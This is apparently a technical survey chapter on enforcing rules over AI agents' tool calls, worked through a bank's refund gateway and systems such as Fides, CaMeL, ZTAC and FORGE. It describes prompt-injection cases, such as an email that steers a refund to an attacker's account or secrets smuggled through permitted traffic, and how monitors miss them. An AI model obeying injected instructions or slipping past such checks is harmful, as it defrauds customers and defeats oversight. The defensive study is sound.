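A monitor that judges each run on its own cannot enforce rules about information flow. Whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the system would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "no messages after reading the secret file", but this also blocks harmless messages.

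### Adding a deadline

"Every dispute is answered within ten days" is a safety property, because the deadline means that any violation happens at a definite time. But the gateway can't prevent a violation, because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a guarantee that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the system before it exceeds the limit. This would be useless to the bank, because halting the agent would satisfy the rule but leave the customer without an answer.

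Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this into the theory by separating actions that the monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an action it can control. Two of the bank rules below are adapted from their examples:

| Rule | What would break it | What the gateway can do |
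|---|---|---|
| No refund for ten minutes after a failed identity check | A refund | Prevent the violation |
| An answer within ten days of each dispute | The passing of the tenth day | Detect the violation |
| An answer to every dispute eventually | No single event | Neither |

An algorithm can determine whether a monitor could enforce a policy described by a finite automaton, but Basin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for policies that need a context-free grammar, the kind used to describe programming languages.

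Detection is still useful because the bank can alert a clerk on the eighth day. A separate timer would have to trigger the alert, since Dogwood has no rules about what must eventually happen and AgentCore evaluates its conditions only when a call arrives.

### Holding actions back and inserting them

A monitor that can change the sequence of actions can do more than one that can only permit or deny them. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, which can suppress an action that a program attempts and insert actions on the program's behalf. An edit automaton can let the program continue as if a suppressed action had gone through, then carry out the whole sequence once it is valid. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

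Suppose every refund must have a matching ledger entry. When the agent calls issue_refund, the monitor reports success but holds the call back until the agent calls record_refund, then carries out both. If the agent never makes the second call, the refund isn't issued. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to block the refund even when the entry was about to follow, because a refund without an entry already breaks the rule. Reversing the order doesn't help if an entry without a refund is also wrong.

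Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every safety property, except degenerate or uncomputable ones, and some liveness properties. One such liveness property requires a program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. The monitor enforces this by holding back all the program's actions until the audit happens.

The method works for what they call *renewal properties*, where an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. The monitor then keeps reaching points at which it can release what it has held. (It must also be able to compute whether a finite run is valid, and doing nothing must be allowed.)

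The bank's rule about disputes isn't a renewal property if disputes overlap. Suppose two customers open disputes. The agent answers the first, a third customer opens one, the agent answers the second, and so on forever. Every dispute gets an answer, but at least one is always open, so the only valid beginning of the run is the empty one. An edit automaton that waited for a later valid beginning would hold everything back forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the same argument for a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens.

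Edit automata also have practical limits. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't fake sending an email if the program needs the reply before it continues. Nor can it safely delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens, or insert one that requires a secret key it doesn't have. These limits matter a lot for agents because they usually choose their next step from the result of the last tool call. To hold back a refund, the gateway would have to return a false success message, and the agent might tell the customer that the money was on its way before the payment failed.

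### Permission, prohibition and duty

Logics of duty usually start from an operator O, where O(a) means that action a must happen. A prohibition on a is O(¬a), a duty to refrain from it. A permission is ¬O(¬a), the absence of a prohibition. Permission to issue a refund doesn't imply a duty to issue one, so a policy that contains only permissions never requires an agent to do anything. The policy engine also runs only when the agent proposes a call.

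Prohibitions cannot express a duty to act. Schneider observes that ruling out more runs cannot violate a safety property. A gateway that refuses every call therefore complies with every policy that a halting monitor can enforce.

### Obligations attached to a decision

XACML can attach *obligations* to a decision. Suppose a bank permits refunds of up to $500 but wants the customer to get a receipt. When the agent proposes a $40 refund, the engine returns "permit" with an obligation to email a receipt for $40, which the enforcement point must carry out. If the enforcement point doesn't understand an obligation or can't fulfil it, the OASIS standard requires it to refuse access, even though the engine returned "permit". Obligations can also accompany a denial, for example to alert the fraud team. XACML also has a weaker version, called *advice*, which the enforcement point may ignore.

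The standard doesn't define any particular obligation. The policy's author and the gateway's programmers have to agree on what "email a receipt" means, so analysing the policy can't show that the gateway sends the right receipt.

The engine returns only the obligations from policies that agree with its final decision. If a permit carries an obligation to log the refund and another policy overrides the permit with a denial, the bank gets no log entry for the attempt. An engine may also stop once it can decide, which omits obligations from policies it hasn't evaluated. OASIS recommends a fixed order of evaluation where this would be unacceptable.

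Refusing access because of an unmet obligation can do harm. In *Obligations rear their ugly head*, a thread on the OASIS mailing list, Polar Humenn wrote that, while his father was in an operating room, he had worried that a hospital system might withhold an earlier X-ray because somebody had attached an obligation to it. At the bank, a broken mail server would block every refund. Making the receipt advice instead of an obligation would avoid that, but the gateway could then ignore receipts altogether.

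### Usage control

Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, generalise access control to *usage control*, in which checks can continue after access begins. They distinguish authorisations, which depend on attributes of the requester and the resource, from obligations, which somebody has to perform, and conditions, which concern the environment:

| | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
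| Authorisation | The user's certificate is valid | Nobody has revoked the certificate |
| Obligation | The user has accepted the licence | The user keeps an advertisement open |
| Condition | It is within office hours | It is still within office hours |

After use, the model only updates records, such as the total usage time to bill. It defines no obligations for this stage, so it can't require someone to delete a file within 30 days of reading it.

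Each obligation specifies who must act, what they must do and what they must do it to. The person who acts does not have to be the requester. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, a child can join a web community only if the parents agree. Similarly, when the agent requests a refund, Maria is the one who must approve it.

Obligations of this kind are preconditions for access. If Maria doesn't approve, she breaks no rule, but the agent can't make the refund. Park and Sandhu deliberately exclude duties that people have regardless of any request. They also leave out "global obligations" that affect only later requests, such as the monthly reports a digital library requires to continue a subscription.

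A rule like the library's could turn the bank's duty into a permission by having the gateway refuse the agent new cases while an old dispute is overdue. This would put pressure on a person who needed the access, but with an agent it might only leave two customers without an answer instead of one.

Checking an action while it runs suits a long operation, such as exporting thousands of records, better than a refund that takes a second. It also makes it harder to define exactly what the system should do. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies continuous control, obligations and concurrency as hard to specify.

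### Changing a call

Suppose the agent drafts an email to a merchant about disputed charge 7731 and includes the customer's full card number. Permitting the email would reveal the number to the merchant, while denying it would stall the dispute. The bank would rather send the email with all but the last four digits masked. A policy engine returns a permit or a denial for the call it receives, but masking requires replacing that call with a different one. In edit-automata terms, the gateway suppresses the agent's email and inserts the masked one.

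A denial with a good explanation might also lead an agent to remove a card number from a call and try again. Uchibeke's system returns a reason code and a readable explanation with each denial. But whether the agent corrects the call depends on the model, and the agents in Sapien's tests didn't always recover from a blocked call. For data with a regular format, like card numbers, masking in ordinary code is more reliable.

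Some changes to a proposed action are worse than refusing it. If the limit is $500 and the agent proposes a $600 refund, the gateway could cut it to $500, but the customer would then receive an amount that nobody decided on. The gateway should report any change to the agent, or the agent will continue as if its original call had gone through.

### Asking a person

The third verdict in Uchibeke's specification, "escalate", sends a call to a person only after the call has passed every rule, so the person can't override a limit. The setting that triggers escalation is in the agent's passport and doesn't depend on the call's parameters, so the published algorithm escalates either every call it would otherwise allow or none of them. The bank would more likely want to escalate only refunds above a certain amount, such as $100.

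Escalation leaves Maria to decide whether a refund is right, so she needs the relevant facts and enough time to consider them. The gateway should show her the exact call it is holding, because the agent's summary might be misleading. Someone may freeze the account before she answers, so the gateway should evaluate the policy again before it runs the call. If she never answers, the bank again has a duty that the gateway can't enforce.

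People who have to approve too many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Suppose the agent proposes 500 refunds a day and Maria spends 30 seconds on each, which adds up to more than four hours. Nearly all the refunds will be fine, so she may well start approving them without reading them, and every refund would still be logged as approved by a supervisor.

According to Uchibeke, Nvidia's security guidance emphasises getting fresh confirmation from the user for each dangerous action. This seems workable only if few actions count as dangerous. The policy engine can help by permitting small refunds and refusing those that would never be approved, without asking anyone.

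### Refusals that leave a task half done

Suppose a customer abroad reports a stolen card. The gateway lets the agent cancel the card but then blocks its order for a replacement because the customer's address changed last week. Both decisions follow the bank's policy, yet they leave the customer without a card. An edit automaton could hold back the cancellation until the gateway approved the replacement, but the thief could keep spending in the meantime.

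The gateway could instead evaluate both calls before running either. If it would refuse the replacement, it could cancel the card at once and bring in a person to arrange a new one. This requires knowing in advance which calls the task needs. A policy written for each task, like Sapien's, can partly provide that information.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents and lists irreversible side effects among the threats. Alongside its permission checks, the software addresses these effects by asking for confirmation, cancelling an action where the tool supports it, refusing when a check fails, and keeping a record that people can replay to diagnose what went wrong. The paper claims no formal guarantees. People could use such a record to find out why the customer has no card, but refusing when a check fails caused the problem in this case.

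### Separate components around one policy engine

The bank doesn't need a new policy language to handle changes and approvals. One component can mask card numbers and another can collect Maria's answers, while the policy engine still returns only permit or deny. A gateway that the bank builds itself could even get three verdicts out of a two-valued engine by evaluating each call twice, with context.approved set first to false and then to true:

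```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  (context.input.amount <= 100 ||
   (context.approved && context.input.amount <= 500))
};
```

| Refund | Without approval | With approval | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Permit | Permit | Runs the call |
| $300 | Deny | Permit | Asks a supervisor |
| $40,000 | Deny | Deny | Refuses |

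Cedar's analysis still works on this policy. For example, it can show that no refund above $500 ever reaches a supervisor and that an approval never turns a permit into a denial.

The order of the components matters once one of them changes calls. Schneider shows that monitors which only halt a system can work in tandem to enforce all of their policies. But if the masking component runs after the policy engine, the tool receives a call that the engine never evaluated. So the final policy check must come after the last change.

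A duty to act needs a component that can start an action. This could be a timer that assigns any dispute to a clerk once it is nine days old. Hublet and colleagues' enforcers, which can cause actions as well as suppress them, could handle both deadlines and prohibitions. If the bank uses a separate timer, it also has to check that the timer is running, because a failed timer produces no call for the gateway to evaluate.

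## What the check can see: effects and the origin of values

Even when the last policy check comes after the last change to a call, the engine evaluates only a description of the operation. A correct verdict can therefore lead to a wrong action. The tool may do something the call doesn't mention, such as emailing the customer's account history to a contractor while it issues her refund. Or the call may look exactly like one the bank would want, even though its account number came from an attacker's email.

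### A grant to email Alice

Zhou and Zhang give an example of a restriction that the policy records but the tool doesn't check. A user lets an agent send one summary, S, to Alice. The structured policy records both the content and the recipient correctly, but the system issues the agent a credential for sending mail in general, and the mail service checks only that credential. If the agent sends S to Bob, the service accepts the message because the credential is genuine. To prevent this, the mail service must check the recipient and the content, or something else must check them before the request reaches the service.

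Zhou and Zhang state the general requirement as a condition on sets. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects that the implementation allows, and ⟦P⟧ is the set that the policy allows. Real effects are things like a transmission to a mail server, so a mapping α restates them in the policy's terms, such as "send S to Alice". The implementation preserves the policy's restrictions if

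α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

In the example, the condition fails because the left-hand side contains "send anything to anyone", while the right-hand side contains only "send S to Alice". Progent's test for a narrower policy has the same form, but it compares sets of calls instead of sets of effects. The condition limits effects but doesn't require any, so an implementation that refused to send any mail would satisfy it, even though the user would get nothing done. For rules about order or running totals, the sets contain whole histories of effects.

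A program can check the condition under three assumptions:

- The policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects are in a decidable language, such as Datalog or conditions over finite sets of values.
- The mapping α never leaves out a resource that a call could reach, though it may include too many.
- The agent has no other way to produce effects.

Existing policy languages can meet the decidability requirement. The other assumptions concern the software around the policy engine, so no proof about the policy can establish them. A gateway governs only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent can also reach the mail server directly, the left-hand side includes whatever the agent can send that way.

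### Describing what a tool does

To compare effects with a policy, the gateway needs a description of them. Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data, and the changes it may make to other systems. A contract for the bank's refund tool could consist of Datalog rules, with a further rule for the bank's restriction on disclosure:

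1. pays(A, M) ← issue_refund(A, C, M)
2. sends(contractor, history, A) ← issue_refund(A, C, M)
3. violation ← sends(R, D, A), not may_receive(R, D)

If the agent proposes a $40 refund on charge 7731 to account 552, the engine derives pays(552, 40) and sends(contractor, history, 552). The bank has never said that the contractor may receive account histories, so the engine also derives "violation" and the gateway refuses the call. Without the contract, the account, charge and amount would not have caused a refusal.

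The check depends on the contract being accurate. If the contract lists effects that the tool can't produce, the gateway blocks useful work, and if it omits real ones, the gateway misses violations. A contract can also become wrong without anyone editing it. If the tool's developer releases an update that forwards histories to a contractor, the tool's name and parameters stay the same, and so does every policy that mentions them. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing the code, the developer's description and the observed network traffic from one version to the next. For a service whose code the bank can't inspect, they suggest trial runs in a sandbox. A trial run can reveal an effect but can't show there are no others, so the bank still relies partly on the developer's word.

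Some systems already describe part of what a call does. In AC4A, each application supplies functions that use an operation's arguments to work out which resource permissions it needs. CeLLMate, which controls agents that use a web browser, links actions such as making a purchase to the web requests that carry them out.

### Resolving names before deciding

A parameter is often a name, and the effect of the call depends on what the name refers to when the tool runs. Suppose the bank permits mail to auditors@bank.example, which is a mailing list. If someone has added an outside contractor to the list, case files sent to the permitted address also go to the contractor. The gateway could avoid this by looking up the list's members, applying the policy to each one, and sending the mail to those people instead of to the list.

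Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, takes this approach with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. A file path is also a name, because it can be a link that leads to a different file. A rule that protects one path may therefore miss another route to the same data. Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs the agent in a sandbox from which it can reach files, programs and the network only through a *broker*. The broker handles each request in six stages:

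1. It verifies the agent's signature on the request.
2. It resolves the request to a concrete object, such as a particular file, program or network address.
3. It applies the policy to that object.
4. It holds the request if the policy requires a person's approval.
5. It carries out the operation on the object it authorised, or fails.
6. It records the outcome in a signed log.

For a file, the broker follows any links, applies the policy to the resulting path, and notes the file's inode number, which is the file system's identifier for it. To read the file, the broker walks down that path one folder at a time, refuses to follow any links, and compares the inode number of the file it reaches with the one it noted.

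Programs are harder to check, because the broker can't work out everything a script will do from the command that starts it. ZTAC therefore limits what each program can do by translating the rules about files into a sandbox for it. A program that passes the check still can't use the network, start another process, or write outside the agent's workspace and a temporary folder.

Commey tested ZTAC and two simpler setups on 74 attacks, checking each time whether the attacker had achieved the goal and not merely what the broker had answered:

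| Setup | Attacks that succeeded, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 66 |
| List of permitted tools and a sandbox for commands | 56 |
| ZTAC | 2 |

Both attacks that got past ZTAC encoded a secret in traffic to a permitted address, so resolving the address correctly didn't stop them. ZTAC also held 14 of the attacks for human review, and the result would be worse if the reviewer approved them. It completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows.

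Commey wrote both the system and the attacks. While building them, he found eight flaws in his own code, seven of which were gaps between a name and an object. This is some evidence that such gaps are easy to introduce, even for a programmer looking for them.

### Between the check and the use

The broker compares inode numbers because a file can change after the policy check. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap, and it isn't limited to files. Suppose the gateway permits a refund at 10:12 because the account isn't frozen, the fraud team freezes the account at 10:13, and the payment runs at 10:14. The engine's decision was correct at 10:12, so a better policy wouldn't have prevented the payment.

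ZTAC can close the gap for files because its broker performs the final step itself. A gateway that forwards calls to a remote service can close it only with support from that service. For example, the gateway could attach the version number of the account record it checked, and the refund tool could reject the call if the record had changed.

An approval can go out of date in the same way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, note that evidence may expire, a new policy may replace the old one, or the agent may alter the action after someone has approved it. They propose tying each decision to one fully specified action and to the versions of the policies and evidence behind it. If the decision is positive, the system can issue a grant, which it checks again at the moment of use and then marks as used. In each of 100 trials, the system received 32 simultaneous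 attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. The bank wants a copied approval to behave this way, but the test kept all its records in one computer's memory, where single use is easiest to guarantee.

### A policy that never reached the engine

In *Beyond Policy Engines*, another paper from the same company, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that a correct ALLOW from a policy engine is not enough to justify executing the action. In their simplest case, an organisation's rules require two policies to be applied to a decision, one that permits the action and one that denies it. The software that collects policies loads only the one that permits it, so the engine returns ALLOW, which is correct for the policy it was given.

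One of the bank's two Cedar policies permits refunds of up to $500, and the other forbids refunds to frozen accounts. If the gateway loads only the permit, Cedar will allow a $40 refund to a frozen account, which is correct under the policy it loaded. Refusing by default doesn't help, because the permit applies, and the missing forbid may go unnoticed until the bank pays a fraudster. Cedar's analysis wouldn't reveal the problem either if the compliance team ran it on the complete set of policies.

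Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep a list of required policies that doesn't depend on which ones the software loaded. Before execution, a separate component checks that every policy on the list took part, in the right version and from the right issuer. It also checks that the engine evaluated the same action that is about to run. For example, if people approved removing member B from a group, the system must not use an evaluation of removing member C. When the component can't obtain information it needs, it reports that the matter is unresolved, which also prevents execution. But the component can't detect that a policy is missing from the list itself, and Wang and colleagues assume the list is complete without offering a way to verify it.

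They tested these checks with Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA), the usual engine for Rego, on a simple policy that limits amounts. They ran each of the 72 scenarios on both engines, which produced 144 records. In 24 of them, the software stopped the request before it reached the engine, as expected. Another 111 matched their expected result, but the checks admitted the action in only six of those. The test therefore provides much more evidence that the checks refuse bad requests than that they admit good ones. The remaining nine records covered unsupported cases and acknowledged limitations.

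A later review found that the checks could still admit an otherwise valid payment request after the required target-member field had been deleted. None of the 72 scenarios had exposed this defect. The researchers had verified the checks against a separately written reference program, but it had the same defect, so the agreement between the two programs was weaker evidence that the checks were correct than it had seemed.

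Wang and colleagues all work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, which may have a commercial interest in the architecture they propose. They concede that an ordinary policy engine inside a correctly built and trusted wrapper could meet the same obligations. This seems right, and it makes their paper more useful as a checklist for a gateway's programmers than as a case for a new kind of engine. A bank that uses Cedar could compute a digest (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) of the policy set it analysed, and prevent the gateway from starting if the loaded set has a different digest.

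### Two identical refunds

Even if the right policies are in force and the tool does exactly what its contract lists, the agent may have taken a value from the wrong place. Consider two versions of the same conversation, in which account 914 belongs to the customer in one and to an attacker in the other:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Account in the bank's record for charge 7731 | 914 | 552 |
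| Account in an injected email | None | 914 |
| Where the agent gets the account number | The record | The email |
| The agent's call | issue_refund(914, 7731, 40) | issue_refund(914, 7731, 40) |
| What the bank wants | Permit | Deny |

The principal, the action and all the parameters are the same in both versions. A policy over these inputs is a function F, and a function gives the same output whenever its inputs are the same:

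F(agent, issue_refund, (914, 7731, 40)) = F(agent, issue_refund, (914, 7731, 40))

So any such policy that permits the refund in version A also permits it in version B. A richer policy language can't change this, because the inputs are the same in both versions. The bank has to supply another fact that distinguishes them.

In this case the fact could be the account number in the bank's record. If the gateway looks it up, a Cedar condition can require the two numbers to match. Dogwood can require that an earlier lookup returned the number, and Sapien's bound variables allow the same comparison. Where the bank has a reliable record, comparing values is simple and probably the best solution.

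But suppose the customer has closed her old account and types a new number into the chat. Nothing in the bank's records confirms it, and a number in an injected email looks just the same. The difference is that one came from the customer. Comparing values also fails for text. If the agent emails a summary of a confidential file, the summary and the file may have no sentences in common. These cases require *provenance*, a record of where a value came from and what influenced it. The language model can't supply that record, because the attacker could use the email to instruct it to name the customer as the source.

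### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* is an older technique that attaches a label to each piece of data and derives labels for anything computed from it. An *integrity* label records whether an attacker could have influenced the data, and a *confidentiality* label records who may read it. Labels track the origin of values roughly as *says* tracks who made a statement, but they record every influence on a value, including those nobody signed.

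If a program computes y from x₁, …, xₙ, then y gets the combined label

label(y) = label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

where ⊔, called the *join*, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of the originals. For integrity, combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. For confidentiality, if a label is the set of permitted readers, the join is the intersection. A summary of one file that Maria and Omar may read, and another that Omar and Lena may read, is for Omar only.

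Language models make this difficult because anything in a model's input may affect anything in its output. If an agent reads one untrusted email, every later call is labelled "untrusted", including a refund the customer plainly asked for. A rule against refunds from untrusted contexts would stop the attack, but it would also stop much of the agent's work.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that reduces this problem by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns an untrusted email, Fides stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, say x₁, so the model's input remains trusted. The model can still use x₁ as an argument to a later call, and Fides then substitutes the text along with its label. A policy engine checks the labels before any consequential call. In version B,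 a bank could refuse to pay an account whose number came from x₁ but allow a refund to the account in the record.

Hiding the data limits which tasks the agent can do. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences, including the final answer, that solve a task when the tools' data is d. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if a single sequence works for every possible d in the set D:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

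An agent that only passes variables around can solve only data-independent tasks, in which the same calls work whatever the data contains. "Forward the latest letter to Maria" is data independent, but "Do what the letter asks" is not, because the calls it requires depend on the letter's contents.

For other tasks, Fides can query a variable through a second, *quarantined* language model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. An injected email may still fool this model, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry a paragraph of instructions, so policies can treat such answers more leniently than free text. Zhou and Zhang object that a single bit can carry a great deal of authority. If the question is "is this draft approved for external release?", a "yes" from the wrong source discloses the draft. The policy therefore also has to specify who may answer that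 question. Zhou and Zhang likewise distinguish evidence from authority. If the user has already chosen Alice as the recipient, a trusted directory may supply her address, but a request in a document to copy in Bob doesn't authorise the agent to send him anything.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo. With suitable policies, it stopped every prompt injection in the benchmark. Without policy checks, some practical attacks succeeded against Fides and every other design they tried, so hiding data alone wasn't enough. With policy checks, Fides completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Without them, Fides's extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3% relative to the basic agent.

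These labels don't track every way that information can escape. Schneider's argument about monitors still applies, since a single run doesn't show what the agent would have done if a secret had been different. Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking enforces safety properties and *explicit secrecy*, which covers secrets that flow directly into what the agent sends, but not secrets that someone infers from which call the agent chose to make.

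### A plan with sources attached

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. A language model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The plan for the bank's refund might be:

```
charge = get_charge("7731")
issue_refund(account=charge.account,
             charge_id="7731",
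             amount=charge.amount)
```

The interpreter records that the account number came from get_charge and checks the origins of the arguments against a policy before it calls issue_refund. If the program instead extracted the number from an email, the interpreter would record the email as the source and the policy could block the call. An injected instruction in the email can't add a line to the program, because the planning model doesn't read the tools' results.

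*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox that controls only system-level permissions. If the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still cause the agent to send sensitive data in a plausible-looking email. CaMeL can stop the same email because it also checks where the contents came from. The paper criticises CaMeL's use of Python, even in restricted form, because features such as exceptions and variables without fixed types make a plan hard to analyse before it runs and weaken the guarantees about information flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple, explicit conditionals. Cedar's designers left out loops entirely for much the same reason.

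### Datalog over an event graph

Fides and CaMeL both change how the agent works. FORGE, the system in Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues' *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged and tracks provenance from outside. It builds a graph whose nodes are events, such as messages, tool calls and results. An edge from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second. Before each action, FORGE turns the relevant part of the graph into Datalog facts and evaluates the policy against them.

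Suppose the agent reads the injected email (event e3) and then proposes the refund (event e5). The facts include untrusted(e3) and depends(e5, e3). Two rules trace the influence through any number of steps:

1. tainted(E) ← untrusted(E)
2. tainted(E) ← depends(E, D), tainted(D)

A strict policy would deny every tainted refund. This would block the refund in version B, but it would also block the correct refund in version A if the agent had read any outside email beforehand. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a policy that considers each argument separately. Adapted to refunds, it reads:

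3. deny(E) ← refund(E), tainted(E), destination(E, V), not anchored(V)
4. anchored(V) ← user_request(Q), contains(Q, V)
5. anchored(V) ← known_destination(V)

After reading an untrusted email, the agent may still pay an account that the customer named or that appears in a trusted record. The negation in rule 3 is harmless because "anchored" doesn't depend on "deny", so the engine can finish evaluating "anchored" before it evaluates "deny".

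Rules 4 and 5 test whether a number appears in a trusted place, not whether the agent took it from there. This usually makes no difference, since the money goes to the same account either way. But the bank has to choose its trusted records carefully. If known_destination listed every account at the bank, an attacker who was also a customer would be on the list, and the policy would permit the refund in version B. The rule should accept only the accounts recorded for this customer.

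Checking where a value came from also can't determine which of several trusted values is the right one. If the customer asks for a refund of her largest charge, the lookup returns all her charges, and each charge number has the same source. For requests like this, Palumbo and colleagues use a policy that takes the criterion, "largest", from the user's message, applies it to the tool's list and requires the agent's argument to match the result. They had to add another rule for an agent that reads the list twice. After the agent deletes the largest file, for example, a new list has a different largest file, and the original rule would let the agent delete that one too. The added rule refuses a target if applying the criterion to any list the agent has read would give a different one.

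FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph is accurate. Extra edges cause unnecessary refusals, while missing edges hide influences from the rules. The guarantee does not cover actions that bypass FORGE's instrumentation, such as a direct network connection opened by the agent's code.

The facts at the bottom of the graph may be uncertain. A classifier might assign a 90% probability that a file contains personal data, but facts in an ordinary Datalog policy are either true or false. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) attaches probabilities to these base facts and carries them through the graph of derivations. It replaces each logical step with a polynomial that gives the same answers when the inputs are 0 (false) or 1 (true), such as xy for "x and y", and x + y − xy for "x or y". These formulas can't simply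 take the probabilities as inputs, because two facts may depend on the same source. If two warnings each have a probability of 0.1 and are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.01, but if they come from the same email it could be as high as 0.1. The bank would still have to choose how much risk to accept.

### The cost in completed tasks

Palumbo and colleagues compared policies on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent, running 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones five times each. All four setups below repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in its own right:

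| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Only the tools that the task seems to need | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Fides's rules, run in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's rules about each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

FORGE got the 33.2% by applying Fides's rules to an ordinary agent, without the variables that Fides uses to keep untrusted text out of the model's input. The figure therefore shows the effect of tracking labels without keeping them from spreading, and does not measure Fides itself. In such an agent, each message from the model depends on everything the model has read, so one untrusted document can block all the consequential calls that follow.

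Checking individual arguments recovered about 29 percentage points of utility, with no clear loss of security. Utility was still 21 points lower than with no added protection, and 11 points lower than with the tool filter. AgentDojo makes such filters look better than they are, as the comparison of Sapien with a tool allowlist showed, so the extra safety over the filter may look small relative to the lost utility.

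Enforcement doesn't have to reduce the number of completed tasks. Palumbo and colleagues also wrote Datalog versions of the business rules in τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, and tried them with three newer models. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail ones, because an agent that had broken a rule could often correct itself after a refusal. But on AgentDojo, agents under the rules about arguments completed only 36 of the 151 ordinary runs in which FORGE had refused a call. An airline's agent that is told to look up a reservation first can do so, but an agent that has already read an untrusted email can't undo that.

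The table counts some attacks that never took effect, because AgentDojo scores one attack as successful if the agent attempts certain calls, even when FORGE blocks them. Without those cases, the attack success rates were 0.3% for Fides's rules and 0.2% for the rules about arguments. In all the attacks that remained, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer to the user. A recommendation requires no tool call, so the policy engine had no request to evaluate.

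## Who writes the rule, and whether it says what was meant

Even if a gateway could see every effect of a call and the source of every value in it, it would still need a rule for judging the call, and the right rule often depends on the task. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant with a tool called send_money. The assistant should call the tool if the user asks it to refund the person who sent her money last week, but not if she asks for a summary of her inbox, when the same call would be theft. A rule fixed in advance must either permit the tool, which leaves the inbox summary open to attack, or forbid it, which blocks the refund.

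A more careful fixed rule helps only partly. It could allow payments only to people who have sent the user money, and only up to the amount they sent. But an attacker who had once sent the user $50 could still get it back by planting an instruction in an email that the assistant reads while summarising her inbox. The rule would allow the payment even though she never asked for it.

Ordinary programs rarely raise this problem because most of them have one job. A payroll program needs the same records every month, so an administrator can write its permissions once. The bank's service agent falls somewhere between a payroll program and a personal assistant.

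### Rules that people write in advance

Fixed rules work best for limits that hold whatever the task. No customer's request should lead to a refund to a frozen account, so the bank's fraud team can write that rule without knowing what any customer will ask. Lawyers can read the rule, and Cedar's tools can analyse it. An attacker's email can't change it, because the team wrote it before the agent read anything.

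The main objection to fixed rules is that nobody can foresee every situation a general-purpose agent will meet. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that such rules therefore block proper actions in some situations and allow improper ones in others. A more mundane difficulty is that the people who know a bank's rules usually work in compliance, and most of them don't write policies in Cedar.

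### Translating the bank's own documents

AWS offers a service that uses a language model to translate written rules into policies. The bank supplies the document and the schema generated from its tools' descriptions. AWS describes four steps for Dogwood:

1. Split the document into single rules, since one numbered clause often contains several.
2. Set aside any rule that Dogwood can't express.
3. Translate each remaining rule, using the names in the schema.
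4. Run Dogwood's compiler, which checks that the policy parses and that every name exists in the schema. If the compiler rejects a policy, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The bank gets back each policy next to the sentence it came from, along with a list of the rules the service set aside.

AWS also runs analysis tools on Cedar policies to find any that permit everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. Suppose a refund rule is meant for gold or platinum customers, but the model writes "and" instead of "or". No customer has both tiers, so the analysis shows that the policy can never permit a refund. AWS reports that this feedback significantly improves accuracy, but gives no figures.

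The second step guards against a translation that passes the compiler's checks but enforces the wrong thing. AWS gives four kinds of rule that the service should set aside:

| Rule in the document | Why Dogwood can't enforce it | What the bank could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Always act in the customer's best financial interest | It names no action or condition to test | Put it in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations |
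| Redact any Social Security number before storing a dispute note | It asks for a change to the call, not a verdict on it | Mask the number elsewhere, or refuse the filing |
| Deny wire transfers at weekends and on federal bank holidays | Dogwood has no days of the week and no holiday calendar | List the dates one by one and renew the list every year |
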